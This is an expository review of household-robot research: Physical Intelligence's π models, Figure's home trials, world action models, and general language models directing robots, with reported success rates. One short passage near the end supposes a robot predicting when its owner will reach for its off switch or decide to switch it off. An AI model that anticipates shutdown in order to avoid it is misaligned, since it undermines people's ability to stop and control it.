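In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of everyday challenges for humanoid robots, divided into five events that each have a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. By December, Physical Intelligence had attempted tasks in all five events.

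Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robots completed three of the gold tasks: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two events they reached silver by turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog mess with a bag. The remaining gold tasks were physically impossible for them because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules don't allow.

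The company fine-tuned its latest model separately for each of these tasks, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Scientific American's headline that robots beat the test in months somewhat overstates this result, since they failed nearly half the time. But the company had put little effort into reliability. It didn't use the reinforcement learning method it had already published for improving its robots.

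Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the tasks, without the earlier training on robots. That version never completed a task, and on average it got 9% of the way through one. The company concludes that large-scale robot pretraining is essential for this result. That is a fair conclusion for nine hours of data, though the Toyota comparison suggests that more demonstrations can sometimes make up for less pretraining. The failure also shows how little knowledge from text and pictures, such as what a key is for, helps a model learn manual skills such as turning one.

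The company's explanation draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. People don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everybody knows how and nobody can put it into words. A network that learns from text therefore learns a lot about mathematics and very little about scrubbing. If this is right, housework is hard for robots mainly because it requires knowledge that has little to do with fraud, hacking or persuasion, which people have written about at length.

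### New tasks and old habits

A successor, π0.7, needs less fine-tuning. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a network with about 5 billion parameters that can use an espresso machine, fold laundry and build cardboard boxes about as well as earlier models that the company had trained for one job each.

Much of the improvement came from a better way of using bad data. A network that imitates good and bad recordings alike tends to produce an average of the two. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with the time the job took, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and gave the network these labels along with the instruction. When the robot is working, the labels are always set to quality 5 and no mistakes. In a test on folding laundry, the network with labels kept improving as the team added lower-quality recordings, while a network without labels could get worse.

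Variety in the data also mattered. When the team removed the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 became much worse at short tasks it had not practised. Removing a random fifth did far less harm. The varied tasks were all ones a robot does with its arms, so this is evidence that variety within manual work helps.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills, and it followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 did. Across all their tests, π0.7's success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them.

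One of those unfamiliar combinations was folding a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the folding data came from smaller arms. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with the heavy arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. π0.7 also gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller arms had tilted the gripper, so it wasn't just copying their movements.

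Other tests show that a robot can easily seem to understand an instruction when it is only repeating a habit. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so a robot that ignored its instructions and did the same would appear to follow them. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, with dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though it had practised only moving food from the fridge to the microwave. Earlier models did badly at both tasks. π0.7 did much better, but for the microwave task it needed a second network to generate an image of the desired result. A high score on familiar requests is therefore weak evidence that a robot understands them, unless someone has also tested requests that go against its habits.

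Without help, π0.7 could not do new tasks that took several minutes. It could press the plunger of a French press or scoop rice into a cooker without specific training, but it could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to supply the plan, coaching it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used records of the coaching to train a network that gave the same kinds of instruction automatically, and the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach.

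Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be certain which tasks were new to π0.7, because their data contains so many scenes. They had collected no robot data for the air fryer, for example, but similar appliances appeared in recordings of people and in other laboratories' data.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers fine-tune its latest models on their own recordings, without needing their own computing equipment (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers can now train the same model for warehouse work or laundry, depending on the data they upload.

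### Which chores work in a new house

Physical Intelligence chose most of the chores in its own tests. Rivière and Denain instead defined six household tasks in advance and looked for any company's best evidence on each one. In February 2026 they rated the tasks as follows.

| Chore | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | Little evidence for new types of clothing |
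| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Often fails at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the dishes, the storage and the surfaces |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills, and no tests with new plants |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot takes the bag from the bin and closes it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No complete pasta dish or salad, and no quick learning of new recipes |

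Only laundry and tidying had good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects. An earlier Physical Intelligence model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Reliability was highest when the items were most alike. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans.

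Cooking is difficult because some mistakes, such as overcooking an egg, can't be corrected the way a badly folded towel can. Kitchens also vary a great deal, and the worst mistakes can start a fire. Rivière and Denain set a higher standard for cooking, too. Their test required a robot that could already make some sandwiches to learn a new one from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted.

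They also distinguish, for all six chores, between coping with a new place and coping with familiar things in an unfamiliar state. A robot that manages in a new kitchen may still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full or a plate has dried food on it. Nobody had properly tested how robots handle unfamiliar states, even for laundry and tidying.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In April, π0.7 replaced the bag in a rubbish bin, peeled cucumbers and sliced a courgette, all tasks in its training data. These are still only parts of the jobs in the table, which require making a whole salad and taking the rubbish to the outdoor bin.

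### Thirty homes in California

The largest test in unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. On 17 September 2026, it released a model called Helix 2.5 and reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). A version without Figure's pretraining completed 9%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the full model's count as 237 successes in 420 trials. All these numbers come from Figure, which ran the test itself.

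According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot in this test had to tidy a living room, make a bed, or fold a towel and put it in a basket. It got no credit for finishing part of a task, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Tidying the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a room with 14 toys in only 56% of attempts, so a robot can handle single objects fairly well and still get a mediocre score under these rules. The π0.5 scores aren't comparable because they give partial credit.

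Only the homes and objects were new in the result Figure calls zero-shot; the robots had trained on all three chores elsewhere. According to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say the system can't generalise at all. If Figure's numbers are right, that is too harsh, since both versions had the same data on the chores and only one coped with the new homes. But the test doesn't show whether the robots could do a chore they hadn't trained on.

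Figure built its previous model on a vision-language model, but it started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it only on Index, its own collection of recordings of human behaviour, as 腾讯科技 explains. So a robot may be able to do three chores in strangers' homes without first learning from the text and pictures of the web. Broad pretraining was still essential, since the model scored 9% without it, but the data was broad in the ways it showed people moving and handling things.

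Together with the failure of the plain vision-language model in the Robot Olympics, this suggests that robots need experience of physical work more than they need general knowledge. The two comparisons used different robots, tasks and data, so they aren't conclusive. Figure's fixed chores also don't show whether its robot could find "something to eat soup with", the kind of request where web knowledge helped π0.5. A network might also learn something about how people behave from recordings of them, but none of the three chores would show it.

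Builders may choose between methods based on the cost of such recordings. Figure says that Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it would take under 12 minutes to add as many hours as π0.5's 400 hours of wheeled-robot housework, although an hour of a person folding towels is less useful for training a robot than an hour of a robot folding them. If recordings of people become this abundant, starting from a general language model will no longer be the obvious way to save money, at least for robots that need only a few fixed chores.

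### How far ahead the robots look

On most of its robots, π0.7 generates one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out only the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds before the network generates more. Cleaning a kitchen for ten minutes therefore takes at least 1,200 separate decisions about how to move, rather than a single ten-minute plan. A sub-task such as "pick up the sponge" links some of these decisions together for a few seconds.

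The second network predicts slightly further ahead. It generates an image of how the scene should look at the end of the current sub-task, and replaces that image after four seconds at most. The image predicts success and doesn't show what would happen if the robot did something else. Ai and colleagues call the network a world model, but π0.7 doesn't use it to compare possible actions.

None of the chores in these tests required the robots to predict what a person would do. The robots had to find the laundry basket, but nobody moved it to see how they would react. A slow robot in an empty bedroom has little need to predict people's actions, unlike a driverless car. But a robot that shares a kitchen with someone will eventually need to, because that person will open a drawer while its hand is inside or put the mugs in a different cupboard.

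Black and colleagues list remembering where things are as a weakness of π0.5, and Nayebi's proof requires this kind of memory. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a system with short-term and long-term memory for tasks that take more than ten minutes. Such memory lets a robot keep track of which steps it has done and where it put things. A robot would also need it to carry out a plan that lasted all afternoon, though having the memory doesn't mean that a robot makes such plans.

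The results also fall short of J. Storrs Hall's test of making coffee in a stranger's home. π0.7 can operate an espresso machine, but the company trained it to do that, and its tests in unfamiliar kitchens involved tidying and cleaning. If getting from the front door to a served cup took five unfamiliar stages and the robot completed each 80% of the time, the top of π0.7's range for new tasks, it would succeed in about a third of homes. At 60%, it would succeed in about one home in thirteen. A person could coach the robot past some of the failures, but under Hall's rules the robot has to ask its own questions, which requires it to recognize when it lacks information.

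## Robots that predict what will happen next

Policies like those that control Physical Intelligence's robots may contain implicit world models. The theorem that competent agents contain world models gives one reason to expect this, and researchers can check by looking inside the network. Other developers deliberately train their robots to predict what will happen next, which makes it easier to tell what the robots predict and how far ahead.

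### Reading predictions out of a policy

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for predictive knowledge in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA trained by behaviour cloning. They used probes, which are simple statistical models trained to recover a particular piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs).

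The experiment used 400 episodes, or about 67,000 steps, from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. At each step *t*, OpenVLA turns the camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding, *e*ₜ. The probe received the activations at step *t* and had to predict *e*ₜ₊ₖ − *e*ₜ, the change in the embedding over the next *k* steps. Predicting the later embedding itself would have been too easy, because the scene hardly changes from one step to the next and a probe could score well by predicting the current embedding.

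The score, *R*², is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average change, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. The best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead, depending on the group of tasks, and between 0.52 and 0.67 at 30 steps. They did better further ahead because the change over a single step is small and mostly noise. The scores fell again beyond about 100 steps.

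Because a probe can learn to predict without help from the network it is reading, Molinari and colleagues also trained probes on the embeddings alone. The probes that used activations did better in every group of tasks and at every distance, so OpenVLA's processing had added something useful for prediction. An early version of OpenVLA, with less training, showed little sign of this.

These results show that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that OpenVLA uses it. To test this, researchers would have to alter the information inside the network and see whether the movements changed. Molinari and colleagues could not do this because they had averaged the activations over the whole image. A network about to reach for a cup must also represent where the arm is going, and this alone would help a probe predict the next images. The episodes contain only what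 followed the movements the arm actually made, so the test can't show whether OpenVLA could predict the result of a different movement, which it would have to do to plan.

Such probes might still be useful for safety. Molinari and colleagues outline a system that would translate the predicted change into readable terms, so that a person could veto a movement before the robot made it.

### Generating the next 1.6 seconds

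World action models predict what will happen next as well as choosing a robot's actions. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They started with a network that had learned from web video to generate video from a still image. They then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot on wheels in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices.

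DreamZero receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction. It refines random noise into 1.6 seconds of video showing what the cameras should record next, together with the 48 movement commands that would produce that video. After the robot carries out the commands, the software replaces the predicted images in DreamZero's memory with real ones from the cameras, so that errors don't build up from one prediction to the next. Then the process starts again.

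If *v* is the predicted video, *a* the movements, *h* the history and *g* the instruction, then

*p*(*v*, *a* | *h*, *g*) = *p*(*v* | *h*, *g*) × *p*(*a* | *h*, *v*).

Here *p*(*v* | *h*, *g*) predicts the video, and *p*(*a* | *h*, *v*), which engineers call inverse dynamics, recovers the movements from it. DreamZero does both with one network. At first it took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement, but Ye and colleagues cut the computing time to 0.15 seconds.

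DreamZero attempted ten tasks in unfamiliar places that were not in its robot recordings, including ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. On average it got 39.5% of the way through a task. VLAs that had already trained on thousands of hours of other robots' recordings got 16.3% of the way, and often tried to grasp something regardless of the instruction. VLAs without that earlier robot training got less than 1% of the way. These scores include partial credit, so they overstate how often the robots finished a task. In a similar test with a single arm, DreamZero got 49% of the way through unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of them, while π0.5 got 33% of the way and finished 7.5%.

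Further training on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the tasks, with no separate record of their movements, raised DreamZero's average progress from 38.3% to 54.3%. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gain could be small. Video seems to provide some of the knowledge that text and photographs lack, such as how a lace moves when somebody pulls it.

DreamZero predicts a video of one future and acts it out. Ye and colleagues describe this video as an implicit plan, but DreamZero doesn't plan, because it doesn't generate several futures and compare them.

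### Searching for a movement

A robot that only has to know where a cup will be doesn't need to predict the wallpaper behind it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of an image. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a description of what was missing. The description can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

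V-JEPA 2 at this stage makes predictions that take no account of what a robot does. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It takes a description of the current view and a possible movement, and predicts the description of the next view. To set a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. If *z*_g is the description of that photograph and *ẑ* is the predicted description after *H* movements, the software looks for the movements that minimise

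|*ẑ*(*a*₁, …, *a*_H) − *z*_g|.

It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, tries 800 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds before each movement.

In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. A VLA called Octo succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Each movement took 16 seconds to compute, so an attempt with 18 movements needed nearly five minutes of computing. When Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, each movement took four minutes to compute and the arm never completed the task.

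This method is closer to planning than DreamZero's, but in the timed tests *H* was 1, so each search looked only one movement ahead, or about 13 centimetres at most. The arm could complete a longer job only because people also gave it photographs of the intermediate stages, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. People had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

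A new photograph can give the arm a new goal without retraining, much as in the separable systems that Millidge described. Like Russell's coffee robot, the software chooses the movement with the best predicted result, but its model learned about movements only from four-second clips of a robot arm.

### Errors at the gripper

Most of DreamZero's failures came from mistakes in its predicted video, because the robot carried out whatever the video showed. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such mistakes hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks.

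The researchers trained an inverse-dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot recordings. The model takes two images and works out how the gripper moved between them. They then tested it on simulated tasks left out of its training, keeping the model fixed and changing only the images. Some images came from recordings of successful attempts, and others from two video models, Cosmos and WAN2.2. For comparison, they also replayed the original movements directly.

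| Source of the movements | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easier | RoboTwin, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original movements, replayed | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Recovered from recorded images | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| Recovered from Cosmos's predictions | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Recovered from WAN2.2's predictions | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Cosmos, with corrected training | 51.7% | 57.7% | 36.4% |
| WAN2.2, with corrected training | 47.0% | 59.6% | 40.4% |

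Movements recovered from recorded images worked almost as well as the originals on the easier RoboTwin tasks. The gap was larger on LIBERO, especially for long tasks. Movements recovered from predicted images nearly always failed. Even with 50 tries at each task, the success rate reached only 4.6% to 6.6%.

The video models used much of their capacity on the background. Their errors were concentrated at the gripper and the places where it touched things, and its fingers looked flat or bent in impossible ways. A video can look convincing even when the gripper is a centimetre out of place, but a robot that copies it will miss a cup it is reaching for.

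Zhao and colleagues corrected this by adding a term to the training loss. In simplified form, it is

*L* = |*f*(*ô*) − *f*(*o*)|² + |*f*(*ô*) − *a*|²,

where *ô* is the predicted image, *o* is the recorded one, *f* is the movement that the inverse-dynamics model recovers from an image, and *a* is the movement the robot really made. A mistake in the wallpaper hardly changes *f*(*ô*), so it costs almost nothing. A mistake at the gripper changes the recovered movement and costs a lot. With this term, WAN2.2's success rate on LIBERO rose from 0.3% to 47.0%.

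The same inverse-dynamics model helped train and test the video models, which could have inflated the gains. But the extra term also improved complete world action models, which choose movements in their own way. LingBot-VA, trained in tidy scenes and tested in more varied ones, rose from 19.2% to 31.6% on the harder RoboTwin tasks. FastWAM also improved, although it doesn't generate images while it works.

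Cosmos and WAN2.2 were both trained on video of far more than tabletops, so they didn't fail for lack of breadth. The correction made them more accurate about the few centimetres around the gripper but added no knowledge of people or the wider world. This is good evidence that the manual part of these tasks requires precision in a small area, and that a builder can improve a robot a great deal without making its world model more general.

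### Following a human example

A robot has less to predict when a person shows it what should happen. Zero-WAM, the model that Zhou and colleagues tested on seven unfamiliar tasks, takes a video of a person doing a task as its instruction. Without further training, it then generates a video of the robot doing the same task, along with the movements needed to do it.

Training Zero-WAM to do this required matching videos of people and robots, which are expensive to film. Zhou and colleagues used general models to convert robot recordings into videos of human hands doing the same job, and collected 74,200 pairs covering about 8,600 tasks. These general models can stay in a data centre while the robot works, as can the simulators used to train driverless cars.

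A model can easily learn to ignore the human video, because on a familiar task the robot's own recent images are usually enough to predict what comes next. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained Zero-WAM to predict several later stretches of video as well, which is hard to do without using the human video. Because the human video shows the robot which steps to take and in what order, Zero-WAM's success is only weak evidence that it could work out the steps itself from a request such as "make some coffee".

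### Whether stronger models close the gap

Ye and colleagues compared two sizes of DreamZero on easy pick-and-place tasks. The 14-billion-parameter version got 50% of the way through the tasks, and the 5-billion-parameter version got 21%. VLAs of similar sizes, trained on the same recordings, made no progress. This differs from the VLM4VLA result, in which larger vision-language models brought no consistent benefit. If the pattern holds, robot builders have a commercial reason to start from the strongest video models available. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and WAN2.2, which did badly in Zhao and colleagues' test before the correction, comes from the same family as DreamZero's starting model.

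In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained V-JEPA-type models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell so smoothly with more computation that a curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the largest. In simulated kitchens, new abilities appeared in a clear order.

| Ability | Training computation when it appeared |
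|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a target | About 10²⁰ operations |
| Moving the hand while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | About 10²¹ |
| Pushing an object towards a target | About 10²² |

Pushing an object took about 100 times as much computation as reaching for a point in the air. All four abilities involve the arm and the things within its reach.

On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and moved it to a new place in 27%. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2's, but here the arm received only a photograph of the final result, with none of the intermediate stages. π0.5 moved objects in 53% of attempts but never succeeded when told to lift one, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in its training data.

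More computation alone may not bring much more improvement. Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with the present data and training method. Training the models to predict ten steps at a time instead of two lowered that limit, and it also made their performance at reaching around obstacles improve steadily with scale.

### Beyond a few seconds

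*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that many widely used world models still predict only one or a few steps at a time, and predict further ahead by feeding each prediction back in as input. Errors accumulate with each round, and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially with the number of steps. Searching for a plan that covers the next hour can therefore be infeasible even when the same search works for the next second.

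One remedy is to predict in layers. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built models whose layers each predict in steps twice as long as those of the layer below. The top layer plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become targets for the layer below, and so on down to the layer that chooses movements. In a simulated maze, using three layers raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. A fourth layer didn't help, and in a block-pushing task the third worsened performance, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

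The upper layers kept the robot's position in the maze but lost track of its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. These layers learned to keep whatever stays predictable over longer periods, which in a home might include when the residents eat, sleep and go out. A layered model trained on long recordings of family life would therefore be more likely to learn people's habits than a model that predicts the next 1.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' models learned about mazes, blocks and tabletop scenes. The researchers compared plans for a real arm with recordings but did not run them on a robot.

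Looking further ahead also requires remembering further back. DreamZero's memory covers only 6.6 seconds. Nayebi proved that competent agents need memory, and *Kairos* (2026) includes a similar proof for predictors. If the best prediction depends on something that happened before a model's memory begins, the model will make errors that a longer memory would avoid, however much it is trained. The proof applies to hidden objects and to effects that take time to appear, such as water coming to a boil. *RM-WAM* (2026) gives a world action model a longer memory by selecting earlier moments useful in the present situation.

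### Predicting people

Internet video often shows people, so a network that learns to predict it must learn something about what they do. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2 anticipates human actions, using 100 hours of video from cameras that people wore while cooking in 45 kitchens. A probe on V-JEPA 2 predicted which of 3,568 possible actions, such as "wash sink", would begin one second later. The right answer was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. In one error, it predicted that the cook would put down a packet of spices when the packet contained tea.

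A robot working beside somebody could use such predictions to keep its arm out of the way. But V-JEPA 2 became less accurate when predicting more than one second ahead, and a person's next action is only loosely related to what they want. Someone who opens a cupboard may be looking for a cup, putting one away or checking whether one is broken. These intentions can look the same on camera for several seconds, and telling them apart does little to help a network trained to predict images until they lead to different movements.

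A robot might predict that a hand will reach its off switch a second before it does. But to predict at breakfast that its owner will switch it off after lunch, the robot would have to know what the owner has decided and why. People reveal much more about their decisions in speech and writing than in their hand movements, so a robot is more likely to get this knowledge from a language model than from video.

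## General language models in charge of robots

Language models already have much of the knowledge about people that robots can't get from video, and researchers now use some of the largest models to control robots. These models start with broad knowledge, some ability to plan and very little physical skill.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at board games, yet could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Physical Intelligence used this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, to explain its results in the Robot Olympics. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort. Another explanation is a shortage of data. *Simulation and Human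 Mocap* notes that a real robot can practise for at most 24 hours a day, and argues that builders can get past this limit with simulated practice.

The paradox is evidence against the by-product claim as an account of where broad ability comes from. If machines became generally capable by mastering housework, skilled housework would have come first. Instead, three months after OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capability, none of the nine general models in one test could reliably load a simulated dishwasher. The necessity claim could still be true, because broad ability could be necessary for housework without being sufficient.

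### Ways to connect a language model to a body

Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic gave twelve general models control of several robots, most of them simulated (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026). The robots included a four-legged robot, a humanoid with 29 joints and an arm fixed in a kitchen. The researchers varied how much of the physical work each model had to do.

| Control method | What the language model produces | Some results |
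|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Motor forces, or small movements of the robot's hand, one step at a time | Could balance the four-legged robot but not stand it up |
| Writing code | A program that turns sensor readings into movements | Balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | The reward, the network and the schedule for reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best walking-robot policies |
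| Supervising a trained policy | Commands to the policy, or changes to the movements it proposes | Simple navigation, and many more kitchen tasks than direct control |

The team combined most of the results into a composite score, a normalised average over robots and tasks, but scored the navigation tests separately. On the composite, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389, more than three times as much.

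Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second, but the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. At normal simulation speed, direct control would have failed simply because the models were too slow, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model computed its next action. Even so, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

The arm did not have to balance, so its simulator kept running. The model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and had to find the objects in the images by itself. It replied with the usual seven numbers for each movement. The tasks came from LIBERO and included putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models never succeeded.

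Better information about position helped a great deal. When the models could move a small red cross around the gripper's camera image to find out what object lay at that point and how far away it was, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A compass reading also helped every model that steered the four-legged robot. Giving models more time to reason made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse. The models evidently knew what a plate and a stove were for but, like the video models in Zhao and colleagues' tests, they lacked precise information about where the gripper was in relation to the plate.

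### Supervising a policy that already works

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a VLA trained to control robot arms. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or substitute its own. Every language model did far better this way than it had alone, but it did substantially worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor because it kept changing movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct more often than it should have.

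The researchers then made up three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do. Some of the newer models detected that its proposals were failing and followed fewer of them. Several got further than MolmoAct had on its own, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks. This suggests that general knowledge helps most when a task falls outside what the robot model was trained to do, as it did when RT-2 was given unfamiliar objects. The evidence is limited, however, because each model had only 36 attempts.

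Even the planning had limits. A language model can be good at planning a project in words but poor at planning a robot's route. In one test, the model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out all the commands for walking through it before the robot moved. Mythos Preview could do this well after one practice run, but neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs. When the researchers put various models in charge of a real four-legged robot, none completed a loop of the office corridors. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door, and another caught the robot's leg in a waste bin it had judged to be out of the way.

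*Butter-Bench*, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, found a similar weakness. Language models directed a robot vacuum through the parts of a butter delivery. The best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for people. A robot vacuum has no hands, so a clumsy grip can't explain the gap. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models in simulated homes coordinated poorly, lost track of tasks and failed to recover from errors.

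One way to separate planning entirely from physical skill is to have a person carry out a language model's instructions. In an informal experiment described on an online forum, a person acted as Claude's body so that Claude could try to make coffee. The model didn't have to grip or pour, but the person already knew how coffee is made. Somebody told to add the water will know where to pour it, and may look for the cup without being asked. Such an experiment can't show how much of the common sense came from the model unless the person follows every instruction as literally as a machine would.

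### A humanoid that can play the piano but can't do the laundry

Models have improved quickly since Anthropic's study. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

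GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Half of Astra's successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Loading the dishwasher was far harder. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. No attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

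Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. In July, no model could even get the same type of robot off the floor, and Berman and colleagues concluded that those models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. The models that succeeded were newer and could learn from practice, but learning to balance a humanoid without help would be an enormous advance in four months, so a ready-made walking controller probably did much of the balancing. If so, the 61% measures how well Astra can direct a robot that can already walk.

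General models are also still worse than specialists at complicated handling. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four leading general models used the same control software. They beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It succeeded once somebody told it to hold the handles.

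A general model may no longer need special training to control a real robot in simple tasks. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, by Vasily Toropov of the data company Toloka (2026), compares ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. The robot succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes when Astra looked at the camera images and chose each movement as it went, but in only 30% when Astra wrote a conventional control program in advance. The program usually identified the right object, but it failed on odd shapes such as clamps because nobody had allowed for them.

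An existing controller moved the joints in both cases, so Astra only had to choose where the hands should go. Each attempt cost about $5, so putting away the roughly 14 toys in Figure's living-room test would cost around $70 if each toy took a separate attempt. For now, that expense gives builders a strong reason to leave the movements to a smaller network and use a general model only to decide what to do next.

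### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning), and a separate VLA that moves the robot. The planner talks to people, monitors the room, chooses the steps and tracks their progress. The VLA turns each step into movements, and can control a humanoid's whole body to walk, crouch and tie knots with a five-fingered hand.

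This resembles π0.5, except that one network names the sub-tasks and another moves the robot. If somebody asks the robot to put the watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the planner might first prompt the VLA to pick up the can, monitor the video until the can is in the robot's hand, and then prompt the VLA to put it in the bin. If the can slips, the planner can prompt another attempt. Parada says the system can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

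Detecting when a step is finished is one of the planner's hardest tasks. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google DeepMind tested ER 2 by asking which fifth of a task each frame of video belonged to, and the model was right 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its answers were off by about a second on average, and a delay that long may be enough to make a full cup overflow.

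The planner uses the VLA as a tool, meaning software that it can call when needed. Hansen and Xu explain that the planner can also call Google Search and any other function that a developer defines. A developer could therefore give it a function for sending email or making payments in the same way as one for opening a drawer.

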